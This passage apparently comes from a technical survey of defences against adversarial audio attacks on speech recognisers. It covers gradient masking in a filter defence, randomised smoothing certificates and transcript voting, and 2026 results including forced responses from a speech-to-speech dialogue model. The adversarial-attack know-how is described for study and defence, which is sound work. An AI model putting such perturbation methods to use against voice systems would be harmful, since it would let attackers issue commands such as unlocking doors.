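The failures at large margins are not good evidence of robustness either. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign that a defense is hiding useful gradients, and the filter may be doing this. A deleted component has a gradient of zero, so the attack gets no signal that making it louder would eventually get it past the filter. Larger steps are more likely to jump over the threshold, and at a margin of 9 decibels, successes rose from 4 to 23 as the step size increased twentyfold. Using a stand-in that lets gradients through the filter might reveal more attacks, and quieter ones.

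Even if Dompteur works as intended, it protects users only when someone is listening and becomes suspicious. It does little against attacks that people hear and accept, such as altered prosody or echo, or against a command played in an empty house. Eisenhofer and colleagues also left out untargeted attacks, which they consider fairly easy to carry out.

### Randomised smoothing

None of these training methods guarantees robustness, so a better attack could still defeat them. Certified robustness is meant to rule that out with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output. Some methods derive the proof from the network's internal calculations, but these methods depend heavily on the network's design. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues formalised for classifiers in 2019, works with any network.

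The developer adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise for every sample comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If one answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation can change the majority as long as

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9, it is about 1.28.

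The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates recordings that get the correct answer from those that get a wrong one. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the original recording is 1.28σ from the boundary. An attacker who moves the recording straight towards the boundary has to cover that whole distance before half of the copies fall on the wrong side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of answers lets the attacker reach that point in a shorter distance.

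With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.026, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible sample value. Spread evenly over one second of audio (16,000 samples), that is 0.026/√16,000, or about 0.0002 per sample. This is about 7 on the 16-bit scale, while the noise that the recogniser has to tolerate has a standard deviation of 655. For speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 1,000, the certificate covers perturbations with an SNR of about 44 decibels or more. The attack by Nafez and colleagues can change each sample by up to 45, nearly seven times as much.

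Longer recordings make this worse because R stays the same while the number of samples grows. For a ten-second recording, the certified change is only about 2 per sample.

### Voting on transcripts

A speech recogniser has far more possible outputs than a classifier has labels. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with a fairly stable recogniser, so no transcript had a majority. They voted on words instead, using a 1997 method called ROVER, which aligns the transcripts and takes the most common word at each position. From "turn on a light", "turn off the light" and "burn on the light", ROVER produces "turn on the light", which is not one of the three transcripts.

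The recogniser also has to understand speech in loud noise. With σ = 0.02, the noise was only 7 to 11 decibels quieter than most recordings, and the word error rate of DeepSpeech2 rose from 9.7% to 63%. Fine-tuning on noisy speech reduced it to 16%, and voting over 16 copies to 12%. For developers who can't retrain, Olivier and Raj filtered out some of the noise before recognition, but the error rate was then 26% with voting.

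They tested the fine-tuned version on 100 recordings with adaptive attacks that averaged gradients over 16 draws of noise. Carlini and Wagner's attack could still force a chosen sentence, but only at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, compared with 27 without a defence. The perturbation therefore needed about nine times the amplitude, and people would hear it.

Untargeted attacks were harder to stop. The defence lowered the word error rate from 100% to 60% at an SNR of 25 decibels, and from 63% to 34% at 35 decibels. Olivier and Raj conclude that their defence withstands all attacks with inaudible noise, and they consider perturbations hard to hear when the SNR is above 20 to 25 decibels. But by that standard, an inaudible attack can still cause a word error rate of 60%.

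They also showed how to certify a transcript by turning it into a yes-or-no question: does the output have a word error rate below k, compared with a reference sentence? If the answer is yes with probability p, then for any perturbation smaller than R, more than half of the noisy transcripts still have an error rate below k. The radius is the same as for two classes:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

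This guarantee counts all word errors equally. In a ten-word command, replacing "lock" with "unlock" gives a word error rate of 10%, so a certificate for k = 20% does not rule it out. The guarantee also applies to individual noisy transcripts, not to the sentence that the vote produces.

Olivier and Raj did not compute any certificates because doing so takes too long. The developer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from noisy copies. If 16 copies all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.65, which gives a radius of 0.38σ. If 10,000 copies all agree, the radius is 3.2σ, about eight times as large, but this takes 625 times as many transcriptions. At a tenth of a second per copy, transcribing 10,000 copies takes about 17 minutes.

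### Certified results from 2026

Small classifiers are fast enough for this. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, certified a network that sorts one-second clips into 12 classes of spoken command, using 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. At σ = 0.02, it classified 92.1% of clips correctly with a certified radius above zero. The median radius was 0.064, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at this σ, so for a typical clip the network gave every copy the same label.

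That radius corresponds to an SNR of 66 decibels. The perturbations of Nafez and colleagues can have almost 90 times the amplitude, so the certificate wouldn't cover them.

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a radius means little without details of how the developer processed the audio. They scaled every clip to an RMS amplitude of 1. For a file with an RMS amplitude of 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.03, the same radius would correspond to 36 decibels. The certificate would look much stronger, but the network would also have to cope with much louder noise.

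If software cuts samples off at −1 and 1 after adding the noise, it also cuts off the peaks of the speech. In one test on the spoken commands, this changed the recording about 270 times as much as the noise had, and the share of clips with a certificate fell from 92% to 80%. The certificate remains valid only for a recogniser that always includes this step. Developers can add the noise to a spectrogram instead of the waveform, but then the radius applies to changes in the spectrogram and doesn't directly measure changes to the sound.

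In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) apply smoothing to a much larger system that listens and speaks at the same time. The system takes in speech through a neural codec, and they add noise to the codec's vectors before the codec replaces them with codebook entries. They add more noise in the directions in which vectors for similar sounds usually vary. They also train the model to respond to noisy and clean speech in the same way.

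They report results for two versions of the system. The version for everyday use adds no noise after training and has no certificate. An attacker with full access could force a chosen response in 8.3% of trials, compared with 91.7% without a defence and 19.4% with standard adversarial training. Training took 1.4 times as long with their method and 3.4 times as long with adversarial training.

The attack computed gradients as if the codec's choice of entries did nothing. Prescott and colleagues found that this shortcut can make codecs look more robust than they are, so a better attack might succeed more often. But the shortcut worked on the undefended model, so it is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

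The other version uses 1,000 noisy copies and certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. The radius applies to the codec's vectors. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate that it corresponds to a perturbation 26 decibels below the masking threshold, but the conversion relies on a measured estimate of the encoder's sensitivity and isn't part of the proof. Their attacks used perturbations between 20 decibels below the threshold and the threshold itself, so the certificate covers none of them. Each decision is also only a choice among nine categories of response, so the certificate doesn't cover the words.

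### What a certificate leaves out

The L2 norm is a poor measure of whether two recordings sound alike. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one sample (1/16,000 of a second) is inaudible, but subtracting the original from the delayed tone leaves a signal only 14 decibels quieter than the original. The certificate in the earlier example covers only differences at least 44 decibels quieter, so it doesn't cover this harmless change, let alone an echo, a different speaking rhythm or speech regenerated by a vocoder. Attacks played through a loudspeaker usually need louder perturbations, so they are less likely to fall within the certified radius.

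A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. It applies to the recording the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker uses a perturbation larger than R and makes it robust to noise, nearly all of the noisy copies may produce the attacker's command, such as "unlock the door". The system would then certify that no small change to the recording could alter that output.
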